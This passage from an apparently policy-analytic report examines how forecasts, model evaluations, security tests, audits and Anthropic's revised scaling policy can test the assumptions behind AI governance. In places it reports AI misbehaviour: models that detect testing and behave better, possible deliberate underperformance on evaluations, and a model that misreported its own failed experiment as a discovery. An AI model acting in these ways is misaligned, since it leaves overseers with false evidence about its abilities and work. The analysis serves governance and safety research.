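The licence appears to make an attack more likely, although it makes one less likely in every case. This is because the forecasters have correctly inferred that a government with a licence has probably had a recent alarm. Officials can avoid the problem by asking separately about futures with and without an alarm, or by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the licence passes.

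Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. The government will either adopt the licence or not, so forecasters can score only one of their two answers.

### Forecasting a disagreement

Forecasts can also show whether two sides would change their minds if they saw the same evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The typical forecast was 20% among the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

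The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. The groups were closer on a broader question with a much longer time horizon. The sceptics put the chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

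This should discourage a government that hopes to settle the argument over AI risk by waiting a few years for evidence. But the sample was small, and the participants already held firm positions when they met. The forecasts also predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so they are better evidence of how people disagree than of how large the risk is.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a 2022 tournament, run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which experts and professional forecasters predicted progress in AI. All of their forecasts about AI test results and computing power that came due in 2024 or 2025 were too low. The game Intelligence Rising came closer, partly by accident, because its designers had made AI advance faster than they actually expected in order to shake players' confidence.

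Researchers can learn more by asking the same experts repeatedly. They can see whether the experts revise their views as results arrive, and which experts predicted the changes. Sarma and colleagues note that the institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025. The panel covers AI's capabilities, adoption and effects.

### How reliable are forecasts of advanced AI?

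Forecasters have almost no track record on AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Tests of AI ability also often stop being informative within about two years, because models reach the top scores or the questions appear in their training data. A forecast about a test score can therefore come true without showing that a model can do the work the test was meant to represent.

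Forecasts also depend on how the question defines the event. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Much of that 69-year gap may arise because full automation also requires people to put the machines to work. The first date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and the second was 48 years earlier. Framing the question differently can move the answer by another 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A minister who hears that "experts expect AGI in 2047" learns little without also knowing the exact question and the survey's date.

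Prediction markets and models based on computing power give earlier dates for AGI, mostly in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect it sooner still. Sarma and colleagues take some confidence from the way different methods have all moved in the same direction. This is reasonable, but the methods are less independent than they look. Survey respondents, market traders and modellers read the same announcements and often each other's forecasts, so one mistaken belief could move them all. People with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, so differences in definition do not explain all the remaining disagreement.

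A published forecast can also change what it predicts, a problem that Sarma and colleagues list among the limits of current methods. If forecasters announce an 80% chance that a small model will become dangerous by 2028, officials may lower the licensing threshold and companies may tighten their safeguards. The event might then never happen, and the forecast would look wrong even though it was useful. A forecast can also make its prediction more likely. For example, a forecast of early AGI can attract investment that brings it closer, or persuade a rival government that it must race.

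Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, rather than to build a plan around one date. They also want more forecasts of intermediate steps, which would establish a track record sooner. A licensing office could start with questions that resolve within months, such as whether evaluators will finish their next three tests before the planned release dates. The answers would test one of the rule's assumptions and show which forecasters are worth consulting on questions that take years to resolve.

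## What do evaluations, security tests and audits add?

Forecasters can put an 80% chance on a small model matching trained virologists by the end of 2028, but someone has to test the models to find out whether one does. Evaluators, security testers and auditors produce much of the hard evidence about AI programmes. Officials who use this evidence have to infer a claim about the world from a finding about one model, one data centre or one company's records, and that inference can fail at several points.

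### From a test score to the licensing rule

Suppose evaluators give a set of virology problems to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the licensing threshold, and it does badly. Officials would like to conclude that the threshold is in the right place. They can do so only if they also believe four other things:

1. The evaluators brought out everything the model can do (elicitation).
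2. A model that cannot solve these problems cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus (proxy validity).
3. Nobody could use the model to cause a disaster in some way the evaluators never considered (threat modelling).
4. Other models below the threshold, including next year's, are no more dangerous than this one (forecasting).

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should have to state and defend such beliefs. They think a developer might be able to defend its claims about elicitation, proxies and threats if the concern is human misuse. Evaluators may then need better access than an attacker would get, such as a version of the model without safety training that they can fine-tune. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to defend the same claims about a model that might cause harm on its own. Such a model could find a way to cause harm that no human had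 thought of, or deliberately do badly on a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI systems typically detect when someone is testing them and behave better as a result.

Forecasting is even harder, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Evaluators instead look for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach.

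| Assumption | What it means for the licence | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage of future threats | Officials have thought of every way the next models could do serious harm | Perhaps one day for misuse; not for models acting on their own |
| Valid precursor tasks | The virology problems measure the early ability that officials care about | As hard as for existing models |
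| Necessary precursors | No model becomes dangerous without first solving the problems | Not rigorously at present |
| Full elicitation of precursors | Evaluators notice the early ability as soon as a model has it | As hard as for existing models |
| Large enough compute gap | Models need much more computing power to become dangerous than to show the precursor | No, because nobody can predict the gap or be sure there is one |
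| Complete tracking of inputs | Officials know about better data, designs and training methods as well as computing power | Possibly, if developers have to report honestly |
| Accurate forecasts | Officials can predict abilities from those inputs | Not without a track record, which nobody has |

A little arithmetic shows why the compute gap matters. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at g times the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better training methods) at which it first shows the precursor. Evaluators test again each time effective computing power has grown by a factor of r. They can be sure of seeing the precursor first only if r is smaller than g, and in the worst case the remaining margin is a factor of

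g / r

If g is 4 and evaluators test after every doubling, they could have as little as one doubling left when they get the warning. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the AI developer Anthropic, gives ninefold growth in a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate one doubling takes a little under four months, so officials who need six months to lower the threshold would be too late. If g is only 1.5, evaluators on the same schedule could miss the warning.

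Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify all these assumptions, with outside experts checking the justifications, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. A regulator who applied this strictly would probably have to halt frontier development now, since they say nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions. That is a large step to take based on an argument about testing. A government that rejects the halt could still require developers to list the assumptions, which would take little effort and make it harder for a developer to present one low score as proof of safety.

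### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test whether results on written problems carry over to laboratory work by watching people attempt that work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in the summer of 2025 that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models, with safety filters switched off. Neither group received training in the procedures.

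Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, so a high score did not mean that a beginner could do the work. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices may not know enough to recognise them. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

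The models may still have made a difference. The researchers designed the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

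The trial's implications for the licensing rule depend on how officials use the virology problems. Officials who treat a high score as a sign of danger assume that people can use a high-scoring model to cause real harm. The trial is evidence against that assumption, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. A test-based trigger may therefore place duties on some developers too early, a drawback that differs from missing a dangerous model. Officials who treat a low score as a sign of safety assume that every dangerous model would score well. The trial provides almost no evidence about this because the researchers deliberately chose models that scored well.

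Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Someone with training could get more help from the same models, and the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The models have also improved a great deal since August 2025, so a government relying on this trial should fund another.

### Time horizons and real work

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart with tasks that take people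 far longer and others that are more open-ended. They report that the abilities models need for AI research are still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

Several strategies depend on what these numbers mean. The case for deterring a superintelligence race, for example, relies on the assumption that AI can take over AI research and give one country a decisive lead. To infer this from a time horizon, an analyst has to assume that METR measured the horizon correctly, that models do as well on real research as on test tasks, that faster research produces much better models, and that rivals cannot catch up.

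The measured trend is fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, that error would shift the date on which models pass any fixed horizon by almost five months. This is tolerable in a five-year plan, but it matters more if officials have made a particular horizon the signpost for an action that takes six months.

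A tenfold increase in the horizon can also represent very different amounts of improvement, depending on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

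The weakest step is from test tasks to real research, which involves judgement as well as problems with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models are improving on this task too, and METR rates the newer ones as borderline, up from clearly inadequate a year earlier.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such measures with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that, for tasks models complete 80% of the time, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the benchmark figures indirectly and the companies may have measured their work differently, but a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement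 alone.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar gap between models' benchmark results and their performance on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of benchmark results.

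*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on an earlier round in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, though a manager would still have sent the work back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models.

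A regulator that relied on the index alone could therefore overestimate how much work these models can do unsupervised. Epoch's tasks are a better guide to unsupervised work, but they come from one research group, which did not design them to measure danger. A ministry worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks would learn more from tasks that resemble those attacks.

Studies of real work also have weaknesses. METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. In the follow-up, some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. The follow-up therefore probably underestimated the effect. As more people come to depend on AI, it will be harder to find anyone willing to work without it for comparison.

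### What a failed break-in shows

Many strategies assume that developers can keep model weights away from hostile states. If they can't, a rival can steal a model and has little need to train its own, so requiring a licence for training won't stop it. The usual scale for judging a developer's security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which defines five levels by the kind of attacker the developer could probably stop.

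| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies |

RAND bases SL4 on an operation by about 100 people who spend a year and up to $10 million, and SL5 on one by about 1,000 people who spend several years and up to $1 billion. In the licensing example, security testers spent a month trying to steal the weights and failed. If there were ten of them, they put in ten person-months of work, compared with 1,200 for the SL4 attacker. Their failure is some evidence that the company could stop a small professional team, but hardly any evidence that it could stop a state, which could also bribe an employee, threaten someone's family or tamper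 with equipment before delivery. Most companies would not let a tester do those things.

Several failed attacks in a row are only limited evidence that a system is secure. Suppose ten equally skilled teams each try once and all fail. This would still happen about 5% of the time if each attempt had a 26% chance of success, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. A state attacker can keep trying after a tester's contract would have ended. At the same 26% success rate, an attacker as skilled as the testers would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

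A test is much more informative when the testers succeed. If ten people can copy the weights out in a month, an agency with a hundred can too, so the premise is false for that company on that day. This inference can fail, for instance if the testers started with passwords that an outsider would struggle to get. The company may also fix the weakness the following week. Officials then have to ask whether it was a single mistake or a sign of how the company works, and the test does not show which.

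The same result can support one strategy and undermine another. A successful break-in undermines a government's strategy of keeping models away from rivals. But it is also evidence for two premises of the deterrence proposal, that a rival could see inside a project and that it could sabotage the project.

Anthropic's policy suggests that protection against states is still an aim. It recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or that could largely automate AI research. The company says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own, but it promises ambitious research into defending against the best-resourced attackers. A government whose strategy assumes that model weights are safe from states today should therefore treat that assumption as false until someone shows otherwise.

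Tests of a model's safeguards have similar limits. CSET points out that most red-teaming exercises examine a single model in isolation, although the harm may depend on the other software connected to it or on the target's defences. CSET suggests always including an unguarded version of the model. If testers get dangerous help from the unguarded version but not from the guarded one, the safeguards are having some effect. If neither version gives dangerous help, the testers may not have known how to ask for it.

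In September 2023, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held a workshop to advise the UK government on red teaming before its AI Safety Summit. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports the participants' conclusion that red teaming is "not a governance mechanism in itself". They considered it useful for known risks but weak at finding unknown risks or chronic ones that build up slowly. They advised governments against building legal mandates around red teaming and preferred requirements for risk management as a whole.

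This was one workshop's opinion, but the reasoning is sound. If testers break into the licensed company and nobody is required to tell the licensing office, the office will carry on as before.

### Compliance audits and performance audits

An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised in its safety framework (a compliance audit) or whether a programme is achieving its aim (a performance audit). Debates about AI audits are often about compliance audits, but only performance audits directly examine a strategy's results.

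About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The policy states that this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A good result shows that the company did what it promised. To conclude that the public is safer, an official must also believe that the promised tests find dangerous abilities, the promised safeguards work, and less careful companies will not cause the same harm anyway.

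Officials can learn more from a bad result than from a good one. Suppose a government decides against a licensing law because it expects developers to follow their own frameworks. If auditors then find that three of the five largest developers skipped tests they had promised to run, the government can conclude that its assumption was wrong without knowing whether the tests were any good.

Illinois SB 315, enacted in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. How much the audits reveal will depend on their criteria. If auditors measure a developer only against a framework it wrote itself, the developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less in that framework.

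In work from the institute AVERI, Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how thorough they are. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. An insurer or a regulator could use the grade to judge how far to trust a clean report. Grading would not change what an audit checks, however, so even the highest grade could not show that the licensing threshold is in the right place.

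*EU Artificial Intelligence Ambition* (2024) is a performance audit by the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances. It examined the European Commission's efforts to build up the AI industry and found that the EU's investment targets were vague and had not changed since 2018. The Commission also lacked a proper system for monitoring how its AI investments performed. A compliance audit might have missed these problems, because it would have checked only whether officials had paid the grants correctly.

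A similar audit of the licensing rule would cover models that never needed a licence. Auditors could choose 20 models just below the threshold, have evaluators test them, and compare the results with those for licensed models. They could also check how long officials took to lower the threshold the last time a signpost indicated that they should. Auditors would still struggle to say how much harm would have occurred without the rule. They would also usually take the rule's aim as given, leaving ministers to choose between safety and delay.

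### Outside reviews of company risk reports

Some AI companies now publish reports on the risks their models pose and invite outsiders to criticise the reports. These reviews go further than a compliance audit because reviewers can say that the company's reasoning is wrong. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment on the quality of the analysis, any disagreements, and whether the company has removed too much from the public version. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and their success should not depend entirely on working for companies like it.

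METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 show that the terms of a review affect what it can find and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR and saw only the company's internal report. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find a bad argument in it, but they can't discover that a fact is missing or false. Anthropic also had the right to block publication or remove passages, but did neither.

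Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to the most disputed premise in the deterrence debate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team could interview staff and see details of the training process, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

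With this access the reviewers learned more, but they could share only part of what they learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that other developers could use it to move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, describe what was missing and disagree with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed, concluding that catastrophic risks had been low but that models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Readers can see that an independent team disagreed, but they have to trust its judgement on the evidence.

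Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying companies' safety claims is premature because most of the claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and a company would gain less by hiring a friendly evaluator. This is a better way to test a premise than checking a company's paperwork. But Cotra's employer would carry out some of those investigations, and the redactions in November show that a company can still prevent the openness the argument depends on.

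Timing is another weak point. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report before it goes to the board. Outside reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, and have 30 days to comment. The company says it will try to have the full outside review finished before the board's review. Until it manages this, an outside review can influence the next decision more easily than the one it examines.

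### What each practice can settle

The table applies each practice to the licensing rule and the programmes around it. "Confirm" has a limited meaning here because every entry in that column concerns a particular model, company or period.

| Practice | Can confirm | Can refute | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | This model has a dangerous ability | "No model below the threshold is dangerous" | Whether people will use the ability, and where the threshold should be next year |
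| Security test | These testers could get in by this route | "This company can keep its weights from states" | Whether a rival needs the weights at all |
| Compliance audit | The company reported its computing power correctly and ran the tests it promised | "Developers follow their own frameworks" | Whether the frameworks make anyone safer |
| Outside review of a risk report | The company's conclusions follow from the evidence the reviewers saw | "This company judges its own risks accurately" | Evidence the reviewers did not see, and risks from other companies |
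| Performance audit | The programme met its targets | "The programme is working as planned" | Whether the aim is worth the cost |

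## What happened when two programmes' assumptions were checked against events?

Some premises are about how rivals and governments will behave over several years, and planners can test those only by waiting. Two AI programmes have now run long enough to compare their premises with what happened. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026, after deciding that parts of the reasoning behind it had not held up. The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and four years later it was still closing gaps in the rules.

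### How Anthropic's policy was meant to work

Anthropic built the original policy on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply specific safeguards once a model reaches a given capability. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to strengthen its protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what such powerful models would be like.

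In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company would therefore have to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

Anthropic never expected one company's restraint to be enough. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) set out the policy's theory of change, or how it had expected the policy to reduce risk. It described four mechanisms and judged how each had turned out.

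| Mechanism | What Anthropic hoped for in 2023 | Its verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal pressure | Staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and so finish them sooner | Worked |
| Race to the top | Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws | Worked |
| Consensus at thresholds | When a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act | Mostly failed |
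| Later government coordination | By the time safeguards became too hard for one company, governments would see the danger and help | Had not happened |

The main evidence on internal pressure is the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic switched on in May 2025. To meet that standard, it developed classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without a policy of this kind. He led the work on version 3.0 and had advised on the earlier policy, so he is judging a project he helped to run. He is also unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

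The race to the top is easier for outsiders to check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, report that eleven other companies had done so by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union also began to require frameworks of this type. The number of frameworks shows only that companies wrote them. Some companies also installed classifiers against biological weapons, as Anthropic had, which is better evidence of a race to the top.

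Consensus failed because it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished, a problem that also limits the trial with 153 novices. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking anyone else to do the same.

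On government coordination, the company concluded that politicians had shifted their attention to competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little support in the US federal government.

Anthropic named three obstacles that together made the old policy unworkable: this "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. On the third, it cited RAND's finding that security against the top operations of the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

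### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Security against state hackers is now only a recommendation to the industry.

The implied commitment to pause is gone. It was never unconditional, because earlier versions contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that in 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". The 2024 version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people believed the promise to pause was binding.

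Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their standard before going ahead.

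Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and it is probably the most dangerous one. The company also admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

Two kinds of publication partly replace the old commitment. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals. Anthropic publicly grades itself against these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must assess the overall danger from the company's models. Anthropic must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of competitors' models.

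In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. This gives outsiders no way to establish that the company failed to pause when it should have.

### The critics

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, because a company planning to rely on the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

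They still think that, without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. In their view, a pause would also have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk and defends the release anyway will not. They add that other companies may cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in exchange. And they argue that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

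The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that a policy can combine firm commitments with looser goals, but finds no firm commitments in this one, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself. His claim goes slightly too far, because the promise to maintain ASL-3 protection does not depend on what competitors do. But Anthropic's board can change any part of the policy, so even that promise binds Anthropic only to the extent that breaking it would harm the company.

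In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned commitments among nine complaints about Anthropic. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility and said that a company can raise the industry's standards far more effectively if it is at the frontier.

That argument reveals a conflict in the original strategy, which relied both on Anthropic's willingness to stop and on influence that the company believed it would lose if it fell behind. Anthropic could have found the conflict in 2023 by running a key assumptions check and asking what would happen to the race to the top if it had to pause for a year.

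The broadest criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, signatories accuse the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the centre's specific complaint about the policy was that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

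The pledges did become weaker, but "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons. A planner can also learn little from the statement about which premise failed. Its signatories include the founders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants it to go faster. They can agree that Anthropic deserves less trust, though they would disagree about whether it should have paused.

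### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky says the main goals were to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause, he says, was never one of them. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and says the company is responsible for that.

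Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff concluded that a model had passed a high threshold, the company would face demands it could not meet, so they had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. With that incentive gone, he expects more honest reports.

The first evidence on this prediction is mixed. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on its models, including some it uses only internally. But in November 2026, METR's reviewers disagreed with the company about whether its models had crossed an early warning threshold. Such disagreements are worth watching, but one doesn't show that the old bias has survived, since the question was difficult and both sides may have been sincere.

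Karnofsky and the GovAI researchers disagree most directly about what a pause would achieve. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the current climate, it would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Williams and Freund think a pause could have helped solve the collective problem. No leading developer has tried one, so neither side has evidence from a real case.

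His last argument is that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. One Roadmap goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards, with results that matched everything outside hackers had found in the company's reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This supports the view that the goal was achievable, but it is weaker evidence that the goal was ambitious, because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

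### Did the premises fail, or did the promise become too expensive?

The premise about consensus failed. Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the biology threshold, and long trials did not settle the question. The premise about governments had also failed by February 2026, at least in the sense that no government was helping companies defend their models against states.

But these failures do not explain why Anthropic acted when it did. Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for strong government action were already well known by then. RAND had published its finding about the highest level of security in May 2024, and Anthropic revised the policy three times over the following year without changing the basic promise. By 2026, however, the thresholds with demanding security requirements were closer. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of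 reaching them within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security ready by then without a pause or something close to one.

Anthropic was closer still to one threshold, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and turned the obligation into a recommendation to the industry.

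The timing of the change looks bad, but Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year, so Anthropic did not improvise it for Opus 4.6. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, and the report covered some of the same issues.

Anthropic also gave up the promise without invoking its own escape clause. In version 3.0 it says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. Planners should sometimes do that, if a warning would come too late to be useful. But the forecast that the race would make the promise harmful came from a competitor in that race, and outsiders had no agreed way to test it.

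Signposts would have provided one. The old policy was full of signposts for models, with thresholds, tests and dates, but it had almost none for its own theory of change. Internal pressure was the exception, because anyone could see whether the ASL-3 safeguards were ready when a model needed them. For the other three mechanisms, Anthropic had set no point at which it would conclude that the premise was failing:

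- **Race to the top:** it never said how many companies had to adopt such policies, or how strong their safeguards had to be.
- **Consensus at thresholds:** it never said whose agreement would count, or how soon after a warning it should come.
- **Government coordination:** it set no date by which governments needed to act.

In 2023, Anthropic could have set a rule that if no major government required ASL-3 safeguards by the end of 2025, it would publicly review its promise to pause. The review might have reached the same conclusion. But the company would have set the rule before it knew what it would have to give up to keep the promise, so critics would have found it harder to call the change self-serving.

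The new policy has a similar gap. It depends on published Risk Reports putting pressure on companies and governments, but Anthropic has not said what it would do if nobody reacted. An obvious signpost would be the number of other leading developers that publish comparable reports by February 2027.

Anthropic has not given up on governments, and Illinois passed its audit law five months after the company's pessimistic assessment. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. In assumption-based planning, this proposal is a shaping action for the old premise. It is also close to what Williams and Freund had asked for.

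### The premises behind the chip controls

The US controls on AI chips are based on the assumptions that Chinese developers will have less computing power if American companies and their allies sell China fewer advanced chips, and that they will build less capable models as a result.

The first step works only if Chinese developers cannot use advanced chips in other countries and Chinese manufacturers cannot make enough of their own. The second step relies on an assumption similar to the licensing rule's, that training compute tracks capability. It has the same weakness, since a developer may reach the capability with less training compute.

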